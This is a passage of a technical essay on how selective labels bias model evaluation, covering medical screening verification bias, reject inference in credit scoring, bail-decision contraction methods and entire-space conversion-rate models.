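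If the people who had biopsies are typical of those with the same scan result, about 67 of the 100 people with abnormal scans have cancer, as do about 50 of the 400 with normal scans. The sensitivity is then 67/117, or 57%, and the specificity is 350/383, or 91%. The scan therefore misses many cancers but raises few false alarms, which is nearly the reverse of what the restricted figures suggest. Precision is 67% either way, because the biopsied people with abnormal scans are assumed to represent everyone with an abnormal scan. Accuracy is 74% in the restricted data and 83% after correction, so the restricted test makes the scan look worse on that measure.

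Rwebembera, Spaziani and colleagues (2026), in *Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria*, found the same pattern in Uganda. Nurses with handheld ultrasound devices screened about 11,200 schoolchildren for rheumatic heart disease, which damages the heart's valves. Every child who screened positive had a full examination, as did a random sample of 3,301 who screened negative, drawn by age group. The examinations confirmed 98 cases among the positives and 24 among the sampled negatives. About 3.2 times as many children screened negative as were sampled, so the nurses had probably missed about 78 cases in total, which would mean a sensitivity of 56%. The researchers' estimate, which also allowed for differences in age, sex, weight and school class, was 60.0%, compared with 80.3% among the examined children. Accuracy rose from 88.7% to 95.7% after correction,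 and precision stayed at 19.5%.

Doctors' decisions about whom to refer can distort the figures even more. In *Effects of adjustment for referral bias on the sensitivity and specificity* (2002), only 1,853 of 14,273 patients who had a heart scan had their arteries examined afterwards, and 95% of these 1,853 had abnormal scans. Ladapo, Blecker and colleagues pooled ten studies in *Referral Bias in the Diagnostic Performance of Exercise Testing with Imaging* (2012) and found that doctors referred 30.2% of patients with abnormal exercise tests but only 2.3% of those with normal ones. The researchers used these rates to correct the published accuracy of ultrasound scans taken during exercise tests.

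| Test | Sensitivity, verified patients | Sensitivity, corrected | Specificity, verified patients | Specificity, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer scan (hypothetical) | 91% | 57% | 58% | 91% |
| Nurses' heart ultrasound | 80% | 60% | 89% | 96% |
| Heart scan, 2002 study | 98% | 65% or 67% | 13% | 67% or 75% |
| Exercise ultrasound | 85% | 33% | 77% | 99% |

The diagnostic odds ratio is much less sensitive to this bias. It is the number of true positives times the number of true negatives, divided by the number of false positives times the number of false negatives. In the cancer example, it is 50 × 35 / (25 × 5) = 14 among the people with biopsies, and it is still 14 after correction. Verifying only some of the positive scans shrinks the true positives and false positives by the same factor, which cancels out in the ratio, and the same happens to the true and false negatives when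 only some of the negative scans are verified. *Diagnostic performance of stress myocardial perfusion imaging for coronary artery disease* also reports that verification bias has little or no effect on this ratio.

The corrected sensitivities are uncertain because they depend on a few missed cases. If the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found one cancer instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would have been 87% instead of 57%. Cronin and Vickers also simulated a screening study of 5,000 people, only 10% of whom had a definitive result. The true AUC was 0.75, but 95% of the corrected estimates fell between 0.58 and 0.86, about as wide a range as a study of 100 fully verified people would give.

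### When researchers count unverified people as healthy

Published corrections to the AUC of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer go in opposite directions. A 2003 study by Punglia and colleagues, which Cronin and Vickers discuss, raised the AUC to 0.86 for men under 60. *Sojourn-time-corrected receiver operating characteristic curve (ROC) for prostate specific antigen (PSA) test* lowered the AUC from 0.959 to 0.770.

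Correction probably moved the AUC in opposite directions because the two studies handled unverified men differently in their uncorrected figures. Punglia and colleagues' uncorrected figure included only men who had had a biopsy, most of them because of a high PSA level, so range restriction made it too low. The other study counted men with low PSA levels as missed cancers only if the disease showed itself before their next screening. It counted those whose cancers caused no symptoms as healthy, so the test seemed right about them and the uncorrected AUC was too high.

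Neither corrected figure is certain. One more missed cancer among the younger men would have cut Punglia's AUC of 0.86 to about 0.78, according to Cronin and Vickers. *Operating characteristics of prostate specific antigen* reports an AUC of 0.678 for any prostate cancer, but all the men in that study had started with a PSA of 3.0 or lower, so this figure also comes from a restricted range.

Using a weaker check for some patients has a similar effect to counting them as healthy. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, if patients with positive results get the best available test and the others get a different one, both sensitivity and specificity are overestimated. In one study of scans for blood clots in the lung, 74 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans did not get the definitive test, and for them researchers relied on whether signs of a clot appeared later.

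### A rule for the direction

Each of these measures except calibration is an average over a particular group of cases, and the gap formula applies within that group as it does to the overall error. A restricted test overstates the measure if the model does better on the group's selected cases than on its missing ones, and understates it if the model does worse.

| Measure | Group it averages over | Too high if the filter favours |
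|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | All cases | Cases the model gets right |
| Sensitivity | Positive cases | Positives the model flags |
| Specificity | Negative cases | Negatives the model does not flag |
| Precision | Flagged cases | Flagged cases that are positive |
| AUC | Pairs of one positive and one negative | Pairs the model ranks correctly |

In a calibration check, the observed rate is too high if, among cases with the same predicted probability, the filter favours positive ones, and too low if it favours negative ones. For example, Rambachan and Roth point out in *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2020) that police search people whose behaviour looks suspicious, so a model trained only on searches will overestimate how many people in general carry contraband.

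Under this rule, the usual warning is partly right, because developers normally train a model on cases that passed the same filter as the test cases. The model has therefore learned most about the kinds of case in the test. Corbin and colleagues give the example of predicting death within a year from hospital records. Patients who never return have no recorded outcome, and a model trained on few patients like them will probably predict less well for them. Corbin and Cook held the model fixed in their simulations, which excludes this effect. Their results therefore show that a restricted test can understate performance, but not how often it does so in practice.

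Results from hospital data are mixed. Ulichney and Coston used records from intensive care units, with simulated outcomes in which older patients were at higher risk and less likely to have labels. Ignoring the missing labels overstated the model's error at every hospital they tested, and more so as selection became stronger. They then used real laboratory results for four conditions. These results exist only for patients whose doctors ordered the test. The uncorrected error was clearly lower than their corrected estimate for one condition at two hospitals and for another at one hospital. Correcting only for missing labels did not remove those gaps, so they came mainly from differences between the hospitals' patients.

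The model can score cases that have no labels, so a developer can often check how the filter relates to the model's scores. If the selected cases have a much narrower range of scores than the rest, the measured AUC is probably too low. If both groups have similar scores, the AUC may still be wrong, as it was when Cook's selector used unrelated evidence.

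## Whether performance can be estimated without new labels

A lender could find out how its model performs on rejected applicants by approving some of them and seeing who repays. That is expensive, so credit analysts have spent decades trying to infer the missing outcomes from existing records, a practice called reject inference. These methods are hard to check without the real outcomes. A few lenders have collected those outcomes by approving nearly everyone for a time, or by approving some applicants at random.

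### The case against reject inference

In *Can reject inference ever work?* (1993), Hand and Henley reviewed the methods and concluded that the distribution of the rejected applicants cannot help unless the analyst makes additional assumptions. A lender's forms may show that it turned away many people with low incomes, but they do not show how many of those people would have repaid.

Analysts usually assume selection on features. *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?* (Crook and Banasik, 2002) explains how a routine update can break this assumption. Suppose a lender's old scorecard, a model that scores applicants, used applicants' time in their jobs, and the new scorecard leaves it out. Among applicants with identical features in the new scorecard, the old one accepted those with long service, who are also more likely to repay. For the new scorecard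 this is selection on the outcome, even though nobody relied on intuition to choose applicants. The lender can avoid the problem by keeping every variable that affected selection, as Zadrozny advises.

Crook and Banasik had data from a lender that gave credit to almost everyone who applied during part of 1997, and recorded which of them its scorecard would have rejected. About two-thirds would have passed. The researchers trained a model on only those applicants and tested it on two held-out sets, one of applicants who would have passed and one of all applicants. Its AUC was 0.793 on the first set and 0.782 on the second, and it classified 76.2% and 70.8% of cases correctly. Testing only on applicants who would have passed would therefore have overstated the model's accuracy by 5.4 percentage points.

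Training the model on all applicants, including those the lender had rejected, raised the AUC by only 0.002, to 0.784. Weighting accepted applicants by the inverse of their chance of acceptance lowered the AUC to 0.777. Crook and Banasik used the weights only in training, so they did not test whether weights could correct the score from testing only on accepted applicants. Their lender also rejected only a third of its applicants, which left less room for improvement than there would be with a stricter lender.

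### Loans approved at random

Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, ran a stricter test using the online lender Monedo's records of small loans in Spain, with 2,409 features for each application. Monedo had scored most applicants, accepting 39,579 and rejecting 18,047. It had also approved a random sample of 1,967 others without scoring them, to find out how its ordinary applicants repaid. A loan counted as bad if the borrower fell at least three months behind, as 39% of the scored and accepted borrowers did, compared with 66% of the random sample.

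Even if all 18,047 rejected applicants would have defaulted, the bad rate among accepted and rejected applicants together would have been only 58%, below the 66% in the random sample. The file may contain only some of the rejected applications, since 69% of the applicants in it were accepted, whereas Monedo historically accepted 20% to 40%. Alternatively, the random sample may have come from a riskier period. At an acceptance rate of 30%, about 78% of rejected applicants would have to be bad risks for the overall bad rate to reach 66%.

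*Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues, 2019), an earlier study of the same loans, shows the direction of the errors. The researchers trained a model on accepted borrowers and tested it on both held-out accepted borrowers and the random sample. The Brier score is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better.

| Measure | Accepted borrowers | Random sample |
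|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.730 | 0.801 |
| Brier score | 0.183 | 0.209 |
| Share who repaid among the 30% rated safest | 84.4% | 79.4% |

The restricted test understated how well the model ranked borrowers and overstated how accurate its probabilities were. The AUC was too low by 0.07, probably because the accepted borrowers were all fairly similar. The default rate among the people the model rated safest appeared to be 15.6% but was actually 20.6%. Crook and Banasik's restricted AUC had been too high, so two lenders with the same kind of filter can get AUC errors in opposite directions.

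The restricted test was also useless for choosing between models. In 2019, Kozodoi and colleagues compared 28 versions of a training method, and the ranking by AUC on accepted borrowers had a correlation of −0.0009 with the ranking on the random sample. They proposed a substitute that needs no outcomes for rejected applicants. It is based on which accepted borrowers a new model would turn away once rejected applicants compete for the same number of loans. The score is the share of defaulters turned away minus the share of repayers turned away, so it ranges from −1 to 1. If the old model would accept 100 people, 20 of them defaulters, and the new one turns away half of the defaulters and a tenth of the 80 who repaid, the score is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. The ranking by this measure had a correlation of 0.41 with the ranking on the random sample, which is clearly better but still unreliable.

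### Drawing labels from old scores

For estimating a model's performance, the 2024 study uses a method it calls Bayesian evaluation. It fills in the missing outcomes at random, using a probability for each rejected applicant:

1. Put accepted and rejected applicants together in one test set.
2. Give each rejected applicant a probability of default, taken from the scores that the lender used at the time or from an earlier model.
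3. Draw an outcome for each rejected applicant from that probability. Someone with a 70% risk becomes a defaulter in about 70% of draws.
4. Calculate the AUC, or any other measure, on the whole set.
5. Repeat the draw at least 100 times, until the average of the results stops changing, and report the average.

The draws are unnecessary for estimating accuracy. If the tested model predicts default for the person with a 70% risk, it has a 70% chance of being right, and the analyst can use 0.7 directly. The draws are useful for measures such as AUC that depend on pairs of people.

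Kozodoi and colleagues compared this with three alternatives by checking each estimate against the model's actual score on the random sample. The table gives the typical size of the error, and the last column is for the default rate among the 20% to 40% of applicants the model rates safest.

| Method | Error in AUC | Error in Brier score | Error in default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore rejected applicants | 0.1234 | 0.0306 | 0.0356 |
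| Importance weights | 0.1277 | 0.0348 | 0.0315 |
| Doubly robust | not available | 0.0506 | 0.1167 |
| Bayesian evaluation | 0.0111 | 0.0073 | 0.0130 |

These errors are absolute values, so they don't show whether the restricted test gave too high or too low an AUC. The model's true AUC was about 0.80, so a restricted test that was off by 0.1234 gave either about 0.68 or about 0.92. The 2019 comparison points to 0.68. The researchers' general statement that testing on accepted applicants overestimates performance is therefore right for the default rate but wrong for their own model's AUC.

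An error of 0.0111 is about as small as this test could detect. With 1,967 borrowers, two-thirds of them bad risks, the measured AUC itself has a standard error of about 0.01.

Importance weights did no better on AUC than ignoring the rejected applicants, even though Monedo's approval process was fully automatic and so probably depended only on recorded features. This is probably because the scorecard always rejected some kinds of people, so there were no accepted applicants like them to weight.

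The same problem affects data from the American lending platform LendingClub. *Hidden Tails* (2026) examined its 390,644 applications from 2012, of which 53,367 led to loans with known outcomes. Of the applicants, 180,903 had a credit score below 660 and another 23,097 had no usable score, and none of them received a loan. More than half of the applicants therefore resemble no borrower in credit score. The platform also recorded the amount that rejected applicants asked for, while the amount recorded for borrowers might already have been reduced. A classifier that estimates the chance of approval could use these recording differences, which have nothing to do with credit risk.

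A doubly robust estimate combines the weights with a second model, which predicts the tested model's loss on each case. The standard version predicts a loss for every case, then uses the weighted labelled cases to correct those predictions. It is right on average if either the weights or the predicted losses are right. Kozodoi and colleagues tested a different version and found it worse than ignoring rejected applicants. Theirs multiplied the known losses of accepted applicants and the predicted losses of rejected ones by weights, then averaged them. The second model also had to learn from accepted applicants alone. Their result is therefore a weak reason to reject doubly robust methods in general. A more serious drawback for lenders is that these methods cannot estimate AUC, which is not an average of losses on single cases.

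### How good the old scores must be

Hand and Henley's conclusion still holds, because Bayesian evaluation makes the additional assumption that the old scores give roughly the right risk for rejected applicants.

The lender whose officers judged character well in group B accepted 10% of that group, and 80% of those borrowers repaid, although only 60% of the whole group would have. If the lender's old scores are based on its borrowers, they give every rejected member of B an 80% chance of repaying. The lender's model predicts repayment for everyone, so the Bayesian estimate of its accuracy is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.85, the same as with importance weights. The true accuracy is 0.75. If the officers had correctly estimated that 58% of the rejected members of B would repay, and had recorded that figure, the Bayesian estimate would have been 0.75.

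The scores used to simulate missing outcomes can also come from the model under test. Suppose the model gives 100 rejected applicants a 30% risk of default each, and the analyst simulates their outcomes using that same 30%. About 30 will default in each simulation, so the model's probabilities will look right for these applicants however many would actually have defaulted.

Kozodoi and colleagues simulated batches of 100 applicants, 70% of whom would default. The scorecard accepted 15% of each batch and learned from their repayment before scoring the next batch. Among the applicants it rated safest, the default rate was 0.014 when measured on accepted applicants and 0.21 when measured on all applicants. For Bayesian evaluation, they drew the missing outcomes from the scorecard's own recalibrated scores. This reduced the typical error from 0.201 to 0.093, which is still about nine percentage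 points.

Some of the gap between 0.014 and 0.21 comes from how the measure is defined. It is the lender's default rate, averaged over acceptance rates from 20% to 40% of the people in the test. When only 30% of applicants would repay, a lender that accepts 40% must lend to some defaulters, so even a perfect scorecard would score about 0.07. In the restricted test, the safest 20% to 40% of accepted applicants are only the safest 3% to 6% of all applicants.

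The researchers then corrupted the old scores by flipping labels at random or shifting all the risks up or down. Bayesian evaluation remained more accurate than ignoring rejected applicants, even when the scores were severely corrupted. They also let simulated staff override the scorecard using a feature that was not in the data, which makes selection depend on the outcome. The Bayesian estimates became less accurate but stayed closer to the truth than the alternatives.

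Their advice that lenders use the method whenever they have data on rejected applicants is probably too broad. In the simulation, the restricted test was so inaccurate that even poor guesses improved on it. For Crook and Banasik's lender, the restricted AUC was wrong by only 0.011, the same size as the Bayesian method's error at Monedo. A lender that rejects few people could make its estimate worse by adding guessed outcomes.

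A lender also cannot tell from its own records whether its scores are good enough. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines data from a German bank that received 9,780 credit applications, accepted 4,000 and saw 169 defaults. Earlier researchers, including the paper's author, had corrected a model of these data for selection on the outcome. The new paper reproduces their results but concludes that the data do not identify that selection. It also cites Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026), who found that accuracy can rise while recall collapses when a lender keeps retraining on inferred outcomes.

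### Correcting the test or correcting the model

Kozodoi and colleagues also tried nine ways of using rejected applicants in training and scored each model on the random sample. Ignoring rejected applicants gave an AUC of 0.798. Labelling all of them as defaulters lowered it to 0.668, and a version of Heckman's two-equation model for yes-or-no outcomes gave 0.744. Heckman's two-step correction with a stronger classifier for the outcome gave 0.803, and importance weights gave 0.804.

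The paper's own method, bias-aware self-learning, did best at 0.817. It discards the rejected applicants who look least like accepted ones, then uses a simple model to label only the people with very high or very low predicted risk. It adds these to the training data, trains a stronger model and repeats until Bayesian evaluation shows no further gain. In simulations, labelling only about 3% to 9% of rejected applicants gave the best results. Labelling them all made the training data more representative but added so many wrong labels that the model usually got worse.

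Heckman's approach did badly in the simulations when the scorecard made all the decisions. It beat self-learning when staff used unrecorded information to override more than about a fifth of decisions, which is the situation it was designed for.

The researchers concluded that correcting the evaluation pays better than correcting the training. They assumed an average loan of $375 and an average interest rate of 17.33%. If the lender recovers half of what a defaulter owes, it breaks even when 29.5% of its borrowers default:

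1.1733 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.295) = 1

A lender that underestimates its default rate by five percentage points will lend too far down its ranking of applicants and lose money on the lowest-ranked loans. *Fighting sampling bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2025), the journal version, calculates returns for a lender that uses each estimate to choose what share of applicants to accept, between 10% and 50%. It reports that Bayesian evaluation raised the return on each dollar lent by up to 5.76 percentage points and self-learning raised it by up to 2.07.

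The preprint also gives the gain per loan as $29.27 from correcting the evaluation and $2.97 from correcting the training. The $29.27 figure is inconsistent with the percentages, because 5.76% of $375 is under $22. Both sets of figures favour correcting the evaluation. This result follows partly from the setup, though, because the lender in the comparison chooses its acceptance rate solely from the estimates. A lender whose budget fixes its acceptance rate would gain less from a better estimate. Crook and Banasik's results also favour correcting the evaluation, because at their lender restricted data distorted the accuracy score by five points but hardly affected the model.

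### Judges who disagree

In a bail decision, a judge releases or detains a defendant before trial. The court learns whether the defendant would come back for the hearing only if the judge releases them. Over 60% of Americans live in places that use models to predict the risk that a defendant won't come back, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025).

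Judges see defendants in person, so their decisions probably depend on information that isn't in any record. In 2017 Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues described this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* and proposed a method called contraction, which relies on some judges releasing more people than others.

Suppose a court assigns cases to judges at random. The most lenient judge detained 100 of 1,000 defendants and released the other 900, of whom 90 failed to appear. An analyst wants to know how many would have failed to appear if the court had instead used a model to choose 800 of the 1,000 for release.

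1. Take only the most lenient judge's cases, because they have the largest share of known outcomes.
2. Rank the 900 released defendants by the model's risk score.
3. The model must detain 200 people, and the judge has already detained 100. Remove the 100 released defendants whom the model rates riskiest.
4. Count the failures among the remaining 800 and divide by 1,000. If 40 of the 100 removed defendants had failed to appear, 50 failures remain, a failure rate of 5%.
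5. Compare this with a stricter judge who released about 800 of every 1,000 defendants. If 70 of those failed to appear, the model would have done better at the same rate of release.

The analyst does not have to guess what a detained person would have done. Judges can rely on private impressions because random assignment gives each of them a similar mix of defendants.

The method assumes that the model would have detained the same 100 people as the lenient judge. An analyst can check this by scoring those 100 people with the model. Suppose 30 of them are not among the 200 defendants whom the model rates riskiest. The model would have released those 30 and detained 30 others whom the judge released. If 5 of those others failed to appear, the model's release group has 45 known failures and 30 people with unknown outcomes. Its failure rate is then between 4.5% and 7.5%, so the analyst can no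 longer be sure that it beats the stricter judge's 7%.

Contraction cannot evaluate a model that would release more than 900 of the 1,000, because no judge released that many and the other outcomes are unknown. It also needs a yes-or-no outcome. It uses only the most lenient judge's cases, so the estimate is imprecise if that judge saw few people. With 1,000 defendants, a failure rate of 5% has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, and with fewer defendants the error is larger. The comparison between judges is unfair if cases are not assigned at random, for example because one judge handles violent crime.

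Contraction is narrower than Bayesian evaluation. It estimates the failure rate that would result from the model's decisions at a given release rate, but not the model's AUC among all defendants. For a court deciding whether to adopt a model, the failure rate is the more useful figure. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes newer methods by Ben-Michael and colleagues that refine the approximations analysts use with such data and use the data more efficiently to estimate a system's performance. They demonstrated the methods in a real criminal justice setting.

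### When every expert makes the same decision

Even the most lenient judge detains some defendants, and there may be some kinds of defendants whom every judge detains. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, 2018) argue that overlap, the condition that every kind of case has some chance of being labeled, usually fails when people choose cases by predicting the outcome, because the cases that experts find easiest to rule out never get a label.

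One proposal is to use the experts' agreement as the missing label. An analyst first trains a model to predict the experts' decision, which the records contain for every case. The analyst then finds the cases with almost no chance of selection, under 5% in the proposal's experiments, and assumes that the experts were right about them. The remaining cases have some chance of selection, so the analyst can reweight them in the usual way if selection depends only on recorded features.

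They tried this on 83,311 reports to a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff decide which reports to investigate, and the researchers had outcomes (whether the child was later placed outside the home) only for those reports. Adding the agreed cases did not change the models' overall performance, probably because there were few reports that staff were almost certain to dismiss. In a partly artificial version of the data, where staff dismissed many more reports and were always right to do so, a model trained only on investigated reports performed poorly. This showed up only when the agreed cases were added to the test.

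That second experiment assumes that experts who agree are correct, which the method also requires. De-Arteaga and colleagues left for future work the case in which experts agree because they share a bias. A test that treats the experts' decisions as the truth also cannot show that a model is better than the experts on those cases.

*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses expert opinion to help evaluate a model that predicts recovery in neurological patients. Treatment decisions determine which patients have an observed recovery outcome. The researchers score the model against actual outcomes where these are clear, and against experts' guesses for the other patients. They call these guesses imperfect but clinically meaningful. Reporting the two scores separately lets readers see how much of the result depends on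 opinion.

### What a random sample costs

Labeling a random sample of the excluded cases removes the need for most of these assumptions. In the lender example with skilled officers, the rejected half of applicants have no outcomes, so the worst-case range for accuracy is 50 points wide. If the lender approved 400 rejected applicants at random, it would find its model right on about 61% of them, with a standard error of 2.4 points. The standard error of the overall accuracy would be about 1.2 points, because half of all applicants were rejected.

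Kozodoi and colleagues called such a sample very costly in 2019. Their later assumptions about loans allow a rough estimate of what Monedo paid. If the lender recovers half of what defaulters owe, and 66% of borrowers default, it loses about $80 on a $375 loan:

375 × (1.1733 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.66) − 1) = −80

For 1,967 loans this comes to about $158,000, or about $443,000 if the lender recovered nothing. Some of these people would have received loans anyway, so the extra cost of sampling was lower. If a better estimate added $20 to the profit on each later loan, the lender would earn back the $158,000 after about 7,900 loans.

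A lender could reduce the cost by sampling unevenly. It might approve one in ten applicants who narrowly miss the cut-off and one in a hundred of the riskiest, and weight their outcomes by 10 and 100. Like the hospital that withheld some alerts at random, the lender would know each applicant's probability of approval, but the large weights would make the estimate less precise. The sample also goes out of date when the economy or the mix of applicants changes, so the lender would have to sample again.

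Lending to a random sample can also harm the borrowers. Two-thirds of Monedo's random borrowers fell at least three months behind, and a person who cannot repay may end up with a worse credit record and more debt than if the lender had refused. But about a third did repay, and a lender that rejects such people will never find out that its scorecard is wrong about them. Methods that avoid new loans reduce privacy instead, because the lender must keep detailed records on people it turned away, as Kozodoi and colleagues acknowledge about their own method.

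In some settings a random sample would be unacceptable. A court that detained people at random would violate the principle that detention is for those who pose the greatest risk, and one that released people at random might endanger others. Contraction is attractive here because it uses differences between judges that already exist. Doctors likewise cannot withdraw or continue life support at random to test a model.

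If a lender has neither random approvals nor varied decision-makers, outcomes from other sources can help. Crook and Banasik describe work by Ash and Meester, who used credit records showing how rejected applicants had handled loans from other lenders. For a set of business leases, this brought the estimated share of bad risks much closer to the true share than ignoring rejected applicants did. At Monedo, training with labels based on credit-bureau ratings produced a model with an AUC of 0.798, the same as when the lender ignored rejected applicants. How useful these labels are depends on how closely the other outcome matches the one the lender cares about, and a lender can measure that match only among the people it accepted.

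## Whether entire-space training removes the bias

Ma and colleagues at Alibaba wrote in 2018 that their entire-space model eliminates sample selection bias. Several later papers, including some from Alibaba, call the model biased. The disagreement is partly about which purchase rate the model should learn.

### What the loss can learn

Training compares the predicted click rate p with the clicks, and the product of p and the predicted purchase rate v with the label for "clicked and bought". Because log-loss is lowest at the true probabilities, training with unlimited data and a network that can fit any pattern drives p to P(y=1 | x) and p × v to P(y=1, z=1 | x). Dividing the second by the first gives

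v = P(z=1 | y=1, x)

This is the purchase rate among customers who click. In the example of 1,000 similar showings, 40 clicks and two purchases, it is 5%.

Entire-space training still needs overlap, because the division works only if P(y=1 | x) is above zero. If nobody ever clicks on some kind of item, p × v is zero and the loss is the same whether v is 5% or 90%. Ma and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that clicked items cover the whole space only if every kind of showing has some chance of a click and there are enough showings.

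The conventional model learns only from clicked items, but its loss and the entire-space model's loss are both minimized by predicting the purchase rate among clickers with features x. With unlimited data and flexible networks, the two models would make the same predictions.

The entire-space loss does not pay more attention to rarely clicked items either. One way to see this is to ask how sharply the average loss per showing rises as v moves away from its best value, which its second derivative measures:

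- Clicked items only: p / (v(1 − v))
- Entire space: p / (v(1 − pv))

With p = 0.04 and v = 0.05, these are 0.84 and 0.80. Both are roughly proportional to p, so the two methods fit v more closely where clicks are more common. Once p is known, unclicked items add no information about what clickers buy. They can still help a real network, because they train the embeddings it shares between tasks and discourage high purchase predictions for items that people ignore.

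### The rate among clickers and the rate if everyone clicked

If the shop had made all 1,000 customers click, the purchase rate would depend on how many of the 960 who did not click would have bought. If 1% of them would have, the rate would be 11.6 / 1,000, or 1.16%. If 10% would have, it would be 9.8%. The shop's records are the same in both cases, so without further assumptions the rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 96.2%. Ahn and Lee (2025), in *On Predicting Post-Click Conversion Rate via Counterfactual Inference*, accept that no amount of data on features, clicks and purchases can determine what non-clickers would have done.

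This second quantity, the forced-click rate, equals the purchase rate among clickers if, among showings with the same recorded features, clicking is unrelated to whether the customer would buy. This condition, called selection on features, probably fails in most shops. A customer whose kettle broke this morning is more likely both to click on a kettle and to buy it, and the shop has no record of the broken kettle.

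A system that ranks items needs the purchase rate among clickers. O'Brien and colleagues, who work on advertising at Twitter, describe the main quantity of interest as the probability that a showing leads to a purchase or installation. For the 1,000 showings, this is the click rate times the purchase rate among clickers, or 4% × 5% = 0.2%. Multiplying the click rate by a forced-click rate of 1.16% would give 0.046%, less than a quarter of the correct value. An advertiser who pays for each click also needs to know the purchase rate among clickers.

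The forced-click rate matters when a shop plans to change who clicks, for example by opening an item's page automatically. Critics of Ma and colleagues are right that the 2018 model does not learn this rate, but a shop that ranks items by expected purchases doesn't need it.

### Weighting each click

Zhang, Bao and colleagues made the first detailed case against the 2018 model in *Large-scale Causal Approaches to Debiasing Post-click Conversion Rate Estimation* (2019). They give an example in which a customer does not click on an item but would have bought it after clicking. The entire-space label for that showing is 0, but the label after a forced click would be 1. They also show that the model's total loss differs from the ideal loss, which compares v with what every customer would have done after a click. This second argument is weak, because the same predictions can minimize two losses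 that differ in value.

Ideally, they write, a developer would train on a "do dataset", for which users had to click on every item. Since nobody can collect one, they weight each clicked item by the inverse of its click probability, which statisticians call its propensity:

L = (1/N) × Σ y × ℓ(z, v) / p

Here p comes from the click network, which shares its embeddings with the purchase network. A doubly robust version adds a third network that predicts the loss e = ℓ(z, v) on every showing, clicked or not. With ê for that prediction, the loss is

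L = (1/N) × Σ [ê + y × (e − ê) / p]

As before, the weighted loss is right on average if p is accurate, and the doubly robust loss is right on average if either p or ê is accurate. *Entire Space Counterfactual Learning for Reliable Content Recommendations* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives formulas for the error when neither is perfect. If the true click rate for an item is 10% higher than the predicted one, the weighted loss is 10% too high. If ê is also 20% too low, the doubly robust loss is only 2% too high, because the two errors multiply. Large weights are a problem here too, since a click on an item with a click rate of 0.1% gets a weight of 1,000.

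The condition that p is accurate is stricter than it looks, because the proof treats each customer's response to a click as already fixed. This means p must be the chance of a click for a customer with that response, but the click network estimates p from the recorded features alone. In the 1,000 showings, it gives all 40 clicked items the same weight, 1 / 0.04 = 25. The two purchases then count as 50 out of 1,000, so the weighted rate is 5%, the same as before. If 1% of the non-clickers would have bought, the correct rate is 1.16%.

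Weighting by recorded features can change the balance between different kinds of showing, but not the purchase rate within one kind, so it matters only when a network cannot fit every kind well and has to compromise. Even then, a shop may not want the new balance. If v is wrong by one percentage point, the predicted chance of a click and purchase is wrong by 0.04 points at a click rate of 4%, and by 0.001 points at a click rate of 0.1%. The original loss already concentrates on the items where errors in v affect this prediction most.

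On the public Ali-CCP data, the AUC on clicked items was 69.2 for Zhang and colleagues' weighted model, 69.3 for their doubly robust model and 68.6 for Ma and colleagues' 2018 model. On all items, the three scores were 65.3, 65.4 and 65.3. The scores for the 2018 model match those in Ma and colleagues' paper to the second decimal place, including the standard deviations, so Zhang and colleagues probably copied them. Zhang and colleagues' own models used larger networks, which may account for some of the small gain. They report no live test.

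### The two faults that ESCM2 set out to fix

Wang, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *ESCM2*, described two faults in the 2018 model. They call the first "inherent estimation bias", meaning that the model's purchase predictions are too high on average. Their proof reasonably assumes that customers who click are more likely to buy. It also assumes that the predicted click rate is unrelated to the predicted rate of click and purchase, which is unreasonable because the model calculates the second rate by multiplying the first by v.

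Suppose half of the showings have a click rate of 10% and a purchase rate after a click of 10%, and the other half have 2% for both. Suppose also that these purchase rates would hold for everyone after a forced click. A perfectly trained entire-space model predicts 10% and 2%, which average 6%, the true forced-click rate. The purchase rate among all clicked items is 8.7%, so clickers are more likely to buy, as the proof requires. But the proof's formula gives an average prediction of 15.6% instead of 6%.

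Wang and colleagues' measurements are more persuasive than the proof. In the Ali-CCP test data, 0.56% of clicks led to a purchase, and the 2018 model's average prediction over all showings was 1.13%. If people who click are more likely to buy than other people, the true average over all showings can't exceed 0.56%. ESCM2's average was about 0.6%. On data from Ant Group, the payments company where the researchers worked, 4.1% of clicks in the test period led to a purchase, while the 2018 model predicted 16.4% and the versions of ESCM2 predicted 11.9% and 12.9%. All three predictions were far too high, probably in part because the researchers had removed negative cases from the training data until 9.5% of clicks led to a purchase. The 2018 model may overpredict because its loss barely constrains v for items with few clicks.

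The second fault Wang and colleagues claim is "potential independence priority", meaning that the model may learn the overall purchase rate instead of the rate given a click, because nothing in it represents the effect of clicking on buying. But the loss is lowest when the model predicts the rate given a click, as the division above shows. To test for the fault, Wang and colleagues matched clicked and unclicked showings with similar predicted click rates and found almost no difference in the 2018 model's predicted purchase rates between the two groups. This doesn't indicate a fault, because v is the predicted purchase rate after a click for both groups and should be similar for similar showings.

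ESCM2 adds one of Zhang and colleagues' losses to the original two:

L = L(click) + L(click and purchase) + 0.1 × L(weighted or doubly robust)

The doubly robust version also has a term that trains the third network. The proof that ESCM2 learns the forced-click rate requires an accurate p. It also requires groups of showings within which clicking is unrelated to the error the model would make after a forced click. This is selection on features again, under which the forced-click rate and the rate among clickers are the same. ESCM2 can therefore learn the forced-click rate only when the original loss would also learn it, given enough data.

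On clicked items, the AUC rose from 60.7 to 61.6 on Ali-CCP and from 75.5 to 77.3 on Ant's data for the weighted version. The standard deviation across runs was 1.3 to 1.8 points.

### A second output for unclicked items

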